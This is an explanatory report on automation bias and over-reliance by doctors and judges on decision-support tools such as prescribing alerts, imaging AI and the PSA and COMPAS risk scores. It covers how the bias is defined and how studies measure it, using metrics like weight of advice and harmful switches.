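# Automation bias and over-reliance on decision-support AI in medicine and the courts

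## Decision-support systems in hospitals and courts

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a computer system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite accessible evidence against doing so. Concern about it has grown in medicine and the courts, where a wrong decision can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. A radiologist may read a scan on which software has already circled a spot, and a judge may have a defendant's risk score when deciding whether to jail them. Both are using decision-support systems, which give a professional an alert, score, diagnosis or recommendation but leave the decision to that person. Over-reliance means following such a system more than its accuracy and the user's own evidence warrant, including evidence the system lacks.

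### In the clinic

Prescribing alerts are the simplest kind of decision-support system. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, other prescriptions and test results. If a rule matches, the software displays a warning, for example that the new antibiotic will strengthen the effect of a blood thinner the patient already takes. The doctor then changes the order or dismisses the warning. If no rule matches, the doctor sees no warning and may take this to mean that the prescription is safe.

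Image-reading AI analyzes X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and tissue slides. A neural network trained on many labelled images marks a suspicious region, scores the likelihood of disease, or does both. Some products instead move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. Depending on the product and the hospital's rules, the radiologist sees the mark from the start or only after reading the image unaided.

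Risk prediction tools use the patient's record (age, pulse, blood results, earlier diagnoses) to estimate the probability of an event within the next few hours, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees a number or a colour beside the patient's name, or gets an alarm when the number passes a threshold. People choose that threshold, and a lower one gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

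A clinician using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, types in a description of the case and gets back prose, typically a list of possible diagnoses with reasons and suggested tests. The clinician decides what to include, so a symptom they leave out cannot affect the answer. Unlike a bare score, the answer takes the form of an argument.

Estimates of how many doctors use such systems depend heavily on what is counted. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 US physicians answered in January and February, has the headline finding that over 80% use AI professionally. That figure is 81% for "awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The share who reported using AI themselves in at least one way was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. Much of this use is reading and paperwork,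 with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 28% to summarise charts. Only 17% use it for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That may change soon, since 45% of the physicians who thought diagnostic help relevant to their work already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own use, and a survey about "AI" probably misses many prescribing alerts, which run on fixed rules that few doctors would call AI.

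### In the courtroom

Courts use risk assessment tools, which are decision-support systems that score how likely a defendant or convicted person is to miss a court date or reoffend. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, judges receive these scores when deciding on pretrial release and sentencing, and parole boards receive them when deciding on parole.

The best documented tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for decisions before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013 from about 750,000 past cases, and an initiative named Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports the courts that use it. As APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out, the tool has nine inputs:

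- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- prior misdemeanour convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Each input carries points, and different inputs count towards different outcomes. The score for failure to appear in court uses four: a pending charge, any prior conviction, recent missed court dates, and older ones. The score for a new arrest uses seven, including age, which the first score leaves out. Software converts both totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For a new violent arrest, the judge gets only a flag that is present or absent.

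Staff look up the nine facts in court and police databases, and the software calculates the scores. The PSA's rules, which APPR (2022) published, forbid scoring by hand and forbid combining the three scores into one. The judge receives the report before the release decision, with the nine facts printed beside the scores. In most places, the prosecutor and defence lawyer get it too, according to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*. The judge may make any decision the law permits, whatever the report suggests.

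The recommendation on a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report comes from a "Release Conditions Matrix", not from the PSA itself. The matrix is a table in which local officials have matched combinations of scores to conditions of release, so two counties can give different recommendations for the same defendant with the same scores. A judge who departs from the recommendation may accept the prediction and be departing only from local policy.

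COMPAS, a well-known commercial risk-assessment tool from equivant (formerly Northpointe), is somewhat simpler than its reputation suggests. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, described it as collecting 137 features and showed that a simple linear formula could match its accuracy. Equivant disputed the number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and that the risk score has six inputs.

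COMPAS also has a separate scale for release before trial. In a fact sheet, students and researchers at Stanford Law School (2019) describe a version with eight items, including pending charges, earlier missed hearings, history of drug abuse, employment, and time in the current neighbourhood. Two items require an interview. The company fitted the scale to data on 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county. Licensed users can see the weights, which are not public. The output is a score from 1 to 10 with a label of low, medium or high.

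The 1 to 10 score shows which tenth of a comparison group a defendant falls in, so an 8 does not mean an 80% probability. The developers chose the cutoffs for the labels, and in the Michigan sample half of all defendants were labeled "medium". The scale also treats a missed hearing and a new felony arrest as one outcome. A judge who reads "high" cannot tell from the score which to expect, though a likely missed hearing may call for only a text message and a likely felony arrest may call for jail.

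Neither tool is what most people now picture when they hear "AI". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on judges and algorithms in *Man and Machine* and conclude that most risk assessment tools in use are classical statistical models, not machine learning. The only working exception they found was a machine-learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights seem to be rounded results from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. More elaborate methods have shown no clear advantage, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because machine learning gains most on rich material such as images and text, while a criminal record can be reduced to a few numbers. Judges are therefore better placed than radiologists in one respect, because a judge can check all nine PSA inputs against the file in a minute and nobody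 can do that with the pixels of a mammogram.

Courts are still adopting risk assessment tools. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and nearly 150 additional counties and cities, three of which adopted it in 2026. All 58 of California's trial courts used some risk assessment tool in the year to June 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). The best national figure comes from a 2019 survey, cited by APPR (2023), in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions had a pretrial tool. How widely COMPAS is used is harder to establish, because equivant told the Stanford group that its contracts forbid naming the agencies that use its pretrial scale.

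### How well the court tools predict

Researchers usually report the accuracy of pretrial risk tools as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court (or was arrested again) had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

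They called this "good to excellent", as is usual in the field. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* reproduces a scale on which "good" begins at 0.64 and "excellent" at 0.71. These labels are generous, since a tool that scores 0.64 puts the pair in the wrong order about 36 times in 100.

In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts. Of the defendants with the lowest Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score for failure to appear, 90% came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest score, 6. Judges should take that difference into account, but a judge who assumes that a defendant with a 6 will not appear will be wrong nearly half the time.

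The violence flag is the item on the report most likely to alarm a judge, but it is also the least reliable. In an earlier study of Bernalillo County, which Severson and colleagues summarise, the AUC was 0.64 for both missed court dates and new arrests but 0.57 for new violent arrests.

Results also differ from place to place. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in this South Dakota county, the PSA did not identify which defendants were likely to miss court, though it predicted new arrests fairly well. The scores for both outcomes predicted better for white defendants than for Native Americans.

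AUC is also limited because it measures only ranking, so doubling every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

The accuracy of clinical systems varies with the disease, the equipment and the patients, so a single range for all of them would mean little. Studies of over-reliance in medicine have to establish accuracy separately for each system.

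### What the system has and what the person has

Even a precise accuracy figure would settle only half of what over-reliance turns on. For the other half, the user's own evidence, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple notation. Let $Y$ be the outcome that everyone wants to predict, such as a missed court date. The tool computes its prediction from recorded features $X$ alone:

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$$

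The judge's prediction draws on more:

$$\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Here $U$ stands for private information, which in this report means informative facts about the case that the professional knows but the tool's data do not include. The term $\varepsilon$ stands for noise, which is anything that sways the judge without bearing on the outcome, such as fatigue or a striking but irrelevant detail. The functions $f$ and $g$ also differ in that only the software applies the same formula to every case.

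For example, a defendant arrested for stealing a jacket might have a pending charge, two missed hearings from last year, and a PSA score of 5 for failure to appear. All of that is $X$. His lawyer explains that he was in hospital on both dates and now lives with a sister who will drive him to court. That information is $U$; the PSA has an input for missed hearings but none for the reason. The defendant also slouches and mumbles, and it is late on a Friday. Those details are $\varepsilon$. Judges usually have plenty of $U$. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* mentions the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing, work and mental health among the things a judge typically hears about and the PSA leaves out.

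The same notation applies to medicine. A woman of 46 comes to an emergency department short of breath. A risk prediction based on her age, pulse, oxygen level and medical history gives a low probability of a blood clot in the lung. The doctor notices that one of her calves is swollen and learns that she got off a long flight yesterday. Neither fact is in her record. The doctor also missed a clot in another patient last week and has thought about it ever since, though that case has no bearing on this patient. *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, a paper on what such software can take over from doctors, assigns statistical patterns to the machine and leaves the clinician to combine different kinds of information into one picture of the patient. In the notation, that work largely means bringing in $U$.

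Ideally, the system would supply consistency on $X$ and the person would add $U$, but people cannot always tell $U$ from $\varepsilon$. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse as private information and demeanour as noise, and a judge looking at a tearful defendant may be unable to tell which of the two they are seeing. A decision against the system's advice can therefore be the best use of a professional's knowledge or a mistake, and the two look alike to an observer.

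Errors are easier to detect in medicine than in pretrial detention. Doctors can usually check a diagnosis against a later finding. A CT scan, for example, will show within the hour whether a patient has a clot, although a doctor reassured by a tool may never order one. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody will ever learn whether the defendant would have come to court. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment therefore could not use the cases of people who had stayed in jail, and the COMPAS pretrial scale is based only on released defendants. This gap also makes it harder to measure whether judges or tools err more.

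The two professions also differ in what a decision is for. Besides predicting what a defendant will do, judges weigh retribution and deterrence at sentencing, and before trial they start from a presumption of innocence and a legal preference for liberty. The judge in the example could accept the score of 5 and still release the man, reasoning that a stolen jacket does not justify weeks in a cell. Doctors also weigh factors such as side effects and the patient's wishes when they choose a treatment, but these have no bearing on whether there is a clot in the lung.

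## What counts as automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, ran a flight simulation with an engine shutdown and compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. In its best-known result, as retold in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire, even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

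A quarter of the pilots erred without automated advice, so the automation can account for only the difference of 50 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues suggested that crews gather less information when a checklist shows them the state of the aircraft, because they read the checklist instead of the instruments. They had the same concern about crews who performed the steps from memory, so the problem was not limited to computers.

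In a definition that researchers still quote, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) later described automation bias, in *Automation Bias*, as errors that people make by using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to rely on the machine's message, or the lack of one, instead of checking for themselves.

The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, software marks a shadow on a chest scan as probable cancer, and the radiologist orders a biopsy even though scans from the past five years show the same shadow unchanged. In court, a database wrongly lists another man's missed hearings under a defendant's name, which gives the defendant a high risk score, and the judge jails him even though papers in the file show the mistake.

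A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor prescribes penicillin, sees no warning and signs the order, though a note in the chart describes the patient's severe reaction to the drug years ago. A judge sees no violence flag and releases a man without ordering him to stay away from his former partner, though the police report describes his threats to her.

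Perhaps people would also miss such things without a machine. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed message six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

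Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. A hospital that buys a decision-support system could likewise have new kinds of errors but fewer errors in total.

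### Evidence within reach

An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system's output. Suppose two doctors each accept a wrong prediction that a patient is unlikely to have a blood clot. One doctor's patient has a visibly swollen calf, while the other's has no sign of a clot that an examination would reveal. The first doctor may have shown automation bias, but the second had bad information. Without this condition, every mistake made with a faulty tool would count as bias, even if the user had done everything right.

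Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if the person could recognise it as contradictory, given the expertise their role requires and their best mental effort. They call this inferential access. The person need not have noticed the evidence, but its presence somewhere in the records is not enough. A nodule's irregular edge is accessible in this sense to a radiologist, but not to a patient looking at the same image. If workload or poor design makes the evidence unreasonably hard to reach, it is not accessible, and the error is not automation bias.

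Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war approved an AI system's targets after only a few seconds on each, which others had called automation bias. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting killings came from wrongful use of the system. By the same reasoning, if a hospital gives a radiologist 20 seconds per scan and she misses a tumour that the software did not mark, the schedule is at fault.

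That seems right as a matter of blame, but it makes the problem awkward to measure. Renaming the error does not help the patient, and under this definition a hospital could lower its rate of automation bias by leaving staff too little time to check. No sharp line separates a heavy workload, which can affect how often the bias occurs, from an unreasonable one, which rules it out by definition. A researcher counting errors on a busy ward would have to report how long a check would have taken.

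### Weak and strong forms

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how a person treats evidence that contradicts the system. In the weak form, the person follows the system without checking. Their example is medical students who used prescribing software and did less to verify its advice. In the strong form, the person pays attention to the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

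In a hypothetical example of the strong form, an experienced radiologist uses software that classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years, both well-established warning signs, and he judges that the nodule is probably not benign. He still discharges the patient without follow-up because he believes the software is more reliable than he is. If he had never looked at the edges or the smoking history, this would have been the weak form.

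The patient goes home with an undiagnosed nodule in either case, but Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference to the system simply because the judgement is the system's. The two forms also need different remedies. A rule that radiologists must examine the edges of every nodule could prevent the weak form, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who has already examined them and still defers to the system.

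It is much less clear whether the strong form is common. Skitka tested for it by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose between the two sources 18 times, knowing each time how reliable both were. If people discount evidence that conflicts with a computer, the students should have favoured the computer even when both sources were equally reliable. On average they did not, and they mostly chose the more reliable source. A similar study with 69 students and a car's computer also found no overall preference for the machine.

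Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people fail to check, which is the weak form. The averages in the airplane study combine two clusters of students, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges. The set-up was also unusually helpful because it gave students both accuracy rates. Nobody tells a radiologist that the software is right 80% of the time on scans like this one and that she is right 90% of the time. People who can weigh a machine's advice fairly when they know both rates may not be able to when they have to guess.

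Jovchevski and colleagues cite two studies in favour of the strong form. In one, pathologists gave up correct estimates for an AI system's wrong ones. In the other, a game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, participants looked at another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among participants who thought the other player "very likely" to refuse, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

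This is better evidence than the pathology experiment in one respect, because these participants had examined the information and reached a firm view before they acted against it. However, a game between strangers is very different from a diagnosis or a bail hearing.

### Neighbouring errors

Complacency, the concept closest to automation bias, is a failure of monitoring in which people detect a system's malfunctions less well than they would if they were doing the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of both and found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. Automation bias concerns the decision, but it overlaps with complacency when a person does not check because no alarm has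 sounded.

Researchers disagree about whether omission errors count as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, which would exclude omission errors from automation bias. An experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gives some support for separating the two kinds of error. In it, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while others only heard that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses reduced omission errors but had no effect on commission errors. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to report omission and commission errors separately, even if both are called automation bias.

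Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate, wherever the number comes from. A judge who hears a prosecutor ask for eight years may settle on a longer sentence than one who hears a request for three. A risk score can have the same effect on a judge who has no particular faith in computers. A researcher can tell anchoring from automation bias by presenting the same number as a person's opinion. If the effect is just as large, little of it is due to the computer. Klingbeil and colleagues ran this type of test when they compared AI advice with expert advice.

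People also make mistakes because they have wrong information. A doctor will act on a false potassium reading whether a nurse typed it in or software imported it, and if nothing in the case contradicts the reading, the doctor has shown no automation bias. An experiment that plants wrong AI advice and counts the resulting errors will include some errors of this kind. To help distinguish them from automation bias, researchers can include evidence that contradicts the advice and a comparison group without the advice, like the pilots with the traditional checklist.

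Following a better source can also be reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task whose results they cannot check themselves.

The opposite error is under-reliance, or following a system less than its accuracy and the user's own evidence warrant. A doctor who has dismissed false drug warnings all morning may dismiss a correct one in the afternoon. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to turn away from a system because one has seen it err. Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015, and it occurs even when the algorithm does better than human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues remark that research explaining automation bias by excessive trust has almost entirely ignored this tendency. An adherence rate alone does not show which error a user is making. A judge who follows 90% of a tool's recommendations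 may be relying on it too much or too little, depending on how accurate the tool is and what else the judge knows.

### Hard cases

If a doctor follows a system that is usually better than she is, and its wrong recommendation harms the patient, a simple count would record a commission error. But she has not shown automation bias if she had no accessible evidence against the recommendation. One bad result also cannot show a bias on the philosophical account that defines bias as a systematic departure from some norm.

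A judge who doubts a risk score but follows it to avoid blame is harder to classify. If he releases a defendant against the tool's recommendation and the man commits a robbery, the press will question his decision. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools such as COMPAS were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it comes from institutional incentives and not from trust in the system.

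However, the judge's behaviour alone fits the definition, because he follows the output despite accessible evidence against it. Excluding him requires knowing his motive, which rarely appears in a court file. The exclusion is still useful, because he is already sceptical of the score and training him to be more sceptical would achieve nothing. His conduct may still be over-reliance, which does not depend on motive.

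In the last case, a hypothetical from Jovchevski and colleagues, a small-business owner whose income is irregular for legitimate reasons applies for a loan. The loan officer thinks she is probably creditworthy but is not confident. An AI system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this sort of income, yet he follows the label because the system has generally worked well for him. Jovchevski and colleagues call this bias if the decision proves wrong, though his reasoning would be just as poor if she defaulted.

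A judge could make the same mistake as the loan officer. In the earlier example of the stolen jacket, this would happen if the judge relied on the score alone to predict whether the defendant would come to court, despite knowing that it left out his time in hospital.

### Deference by an unsure user

The loan officer example is meant to answer sceptics who doubt that strong automation bias exists. Someone who is unsure of their own judgement and has seen a system do well may be sensible to follow it, and sensible deference is not a bias. Excluding such cases leaves only people who are confident that the system is wrong and follow it anyway. The pathology experiment cannot show whether such people exist, since it did not control for the participants' confidence.

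Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the user's confidence is irrelevant. The strong form involves overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its actual performance warrants. How sure the user feels does not change whether their reliance matches that performance. Low confidence may explain why someone overtrusts a system, but it does not make the trust appropriate.

This is correct, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Jovchevski and colleagues judge calibration by whether decisions turn out right or wrong, and a good policy can produce a wrong decision. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 scans, and the system is right about 75 of them. If the doctor always defers to the system, she makes 25 errors, each time abandoning a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Those 25 cases look exactly like strong automation bias, but she would have made 75 errors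 if she had always kept to her own view.

The doctor's confidence is also evidence of how much she should rely on the system, though it is not part of the definition. Her reliance should depend partly on how often she is right about this kind of scan. If she tends to feel unsure on the scans she gets wrong, her doubt is a good reason to give the system more weight.

The loan officer's case is a stronger answer to the objection because it does not depend on counting errors. He ignores a specific reason to distrust the output for this applicant. The doctor with the 100 scans would be in his position if she could tell which 25 the system was likely to get wrong, for instance because they all came from an old machine whose scans it handled badly. The game in Klingbeil and colleagues' study also provides evidence against the objection, since many participants acted against a judgement they had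 called very likely. The strong form therefore still holds, but it covers fewer cases than a count of overturned correct judgements would suggest.

Jovchevski and colleagues come close to this position when they discuss autonomy. They accept that a person may reasonably think one output is mistaken and still regard the system as more reliable overall. They find it harder to justify repeatedly giving up correct judgements for wrong outputs without ever trusting the system less. Detecting this pattern requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, across many cases, including those in which following the system helped.

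## How over-reliance is measured

How often a person follows a system is easy to measure, but it does not show whether they follow it too much. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. User A follows all 80 correct outputs and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. User B follows 65 of the correct outputs and all 20 wrong ones. Both follow the system in 85 cases and override it in 15. All of A's overrides correct mistakes, so A is right in 95 cases. All of B's overrides introduce mistakes, so B is right in only 65 cases, 15 fewer than if B had always followed the system.

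Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the relationship as a sum, with each term a percentage of all cases:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{correct adherence} + \text{correct overrides}$$

For A this is 80 + 15 = 95, and for B it is 65 + 0 = 65. With this system and an adherence rate of 85%, nobody could do better than A or worse than B. A hospital that knows only that its doctors accept 85% of the system's suggestions can't tell whether their performance is closer to A's or to B's.

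Asking users how much they trust a system is also a poor way to measure over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which also collected users' own ratings of such things as trust and confidence, and concluded that these ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option.

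### Error rate under wrong advice

The most direct measure counts how often people follow the system when it is wrong:

$$\text{error rate under wrong advice} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations followed}}{\text{wrong recommendations given}}$$

This measure is 25% for user A and 100% for user B. Thirteen of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a measure of this kind.

If over-reliance is measured only by how often people accept incorrect advice, someone who rejects every recommendation scores a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore often also measure how often people accept correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong.

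A combined score can also mislead because, if most advice is right, people can raise the score just by following advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

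These rates also cannot show, in any combination, whether the advice caused the error. If a radiologist thinks a cancerous nodule is benign, sees the software label it benign and sends the patient home, she has followed wrong advice, but she might have made the same mistake without it.

### Switches from a first judgement

To find out what people would have decided alone, researchers can ask for a first judgement, show the system's advice and then ask for a final decision. In a yes-or-no case where the first judgement and the advice disagree, one of them is right and the participant can side with either, so there are four possible results.

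| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override |

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, used this method with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tumour tissue. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's figure on the screen, producing 560 assisted estimates. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the set.

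Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. They used 25% as the threshold, which is the share one kind of DNA test requires. Suppose the true share is 15%. An expert's first estimate of 20% is right, and the AI system's estimate of 40% is wrong. If the expert changes her estimate to 30% after seeing the AI's, she has made a harmful switch.

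The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 were helpful and 38 harmful. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 by all 560 assisted estimates and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. Dividing the 38 by the 67 switches gives 57%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 7% is the share of all assisted estimates that ended in a harmful switch, so it depends heavily on how often the system was wrong. The 57% is the share of switches that were harmful. It also depends on the system, because if the system is wrong in most disagreements, even an expert who switches at random will make mostly harmful switches.

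Measuring the tendency to abandon a correct judgement requires a third denominator, the number of times an expert who was right received wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues do not report it. If it happened 100 times, the experts gave in 38% of the time, and if it happened 300 times, about 13%. The same gap weakens another of their conclusions, that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted them. They base this on only 67 switches in 560 estimates, but the 560 include every case in which the expert and the AI were already on the same side of the threshold and no switch was possible.

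The experts' estimates became more accurate on average, so the 38 harmful switches do not prove that the AI made the experts worse. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A count of switches leaves out large improvements that do not cross the threshold, such as a move from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40%.

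Some of the 67 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and one who says 24% in the first round could easily say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The 38 harmful switches therefore probably include some that the AI did not cause. A second unaided reading by some of the experts would have shown how often they change their answers without advice, but the experiment did not include one.

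### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice instead of whether they cross a line. The weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor first puts the risk of a blood clot at 30%, reads a system's estimate of 70% and settles on 60%, she has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

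The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, it can give very large weights. A doctor who starts at 68%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 74% gets a weight of 3 for a change of 6 points. Researchers often lower weights above 1 to 1 and raise negative weights to 0. Raising the negative weights hides the people who moved away from the advice.

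*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. Because distances have no direction, the variant can give the same score to someone who stops short of the advice and someone who overshoots it. In the blood clot example, a final estimate of 60% still gives 0.75, but so does 90%, which overshoots the advice by 20 points.

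Judging whether a weight is too high also requires a benchmark. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an algorithm's help moved 54%. They also cite 50% as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. That fits a case where both sources are equally accurate, since it is then best to average them. If the system's typical error is half the doctor's, and the errors are independent and not skewed in either direction, the best weight is 0.8. A weight of 0.75 would then be slight under-reliance, but it would be serious over-reliance if the system were less accurate than the doctor.

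*Stuck on Suggestions* reanalyses the data from the 28 experts with these tools to separate automation bias from anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues kept the harmful switches as their measure of automation bias. For anchoring, they fitted a regression that predicts each assisted estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure got nearly as much weight (0.44) as the expert's first estimate (0.55). The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

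The countdown did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without it. However, the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive.

Splitting the data by whether the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate bears more directly on over-reliance. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could apparently recognise bad advice to some extent, but not well enough to disregard it. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably have come closer on a second try even without the AI, and so would have appeared to follow the better advice.

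Experts gave the AI's advice less weight if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could protect them from bad advice or lead them to disregard good advice.

The reanalysis separates two measurements, but it can't separate two causes, because no group of experts received the same numbers as a colleague's opinion.

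### Separate rates for good and bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagree, and they keep two scores apart. In the terms of the table above, and following the formulas as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them out, the scores are

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{helpful switches}}{\text{helpful switches} + \text{mistaken overrides}}$$

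$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{justified overrides}}{\text{justified overrides} + \text{harmful switches}}$$

Suppose a doctor reads 70 of 100 scans correctly and the system reads 80 correctly. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so only the system is right on 20 and only the doctor is right on 10. After seeing the system's advice, the doctor switches to its answer on 15 of the 20 and on 5 of the 10. Her relative AI reliance is 75%, because she accepted correct advice on 15 of 20 scans. Her relative self-reliance is 50%, because she kept her own correct answer on 5 of 10. Low relative AI reliance would mean that she rejects good advice, and low relative self-reliance means that bad advice misleads her.

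The choice of measure changes the result even for this one doctor. By the simple error rate, she followed wrong advice on 15 of the 20 scans the system got wrong, or 75%, but those 15 include 10 scans she had already misread on her own. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those 10, and by their method wrong advice misled her on 5 of the other 10, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis found the older error-rate method in 10 of the 22 experiments they examined and Schemmer's in another 10, so two papers with similar "over-reliance" figures may have measured different things.

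Leaving out the cases of agreement makes sense if the aim is to isolate how advice influences someone who disagreed with it. But agreement can also do harm. If the system had not confirmed her mistake, the doctor might have looked at some of those 10 scans again and found the tumour.

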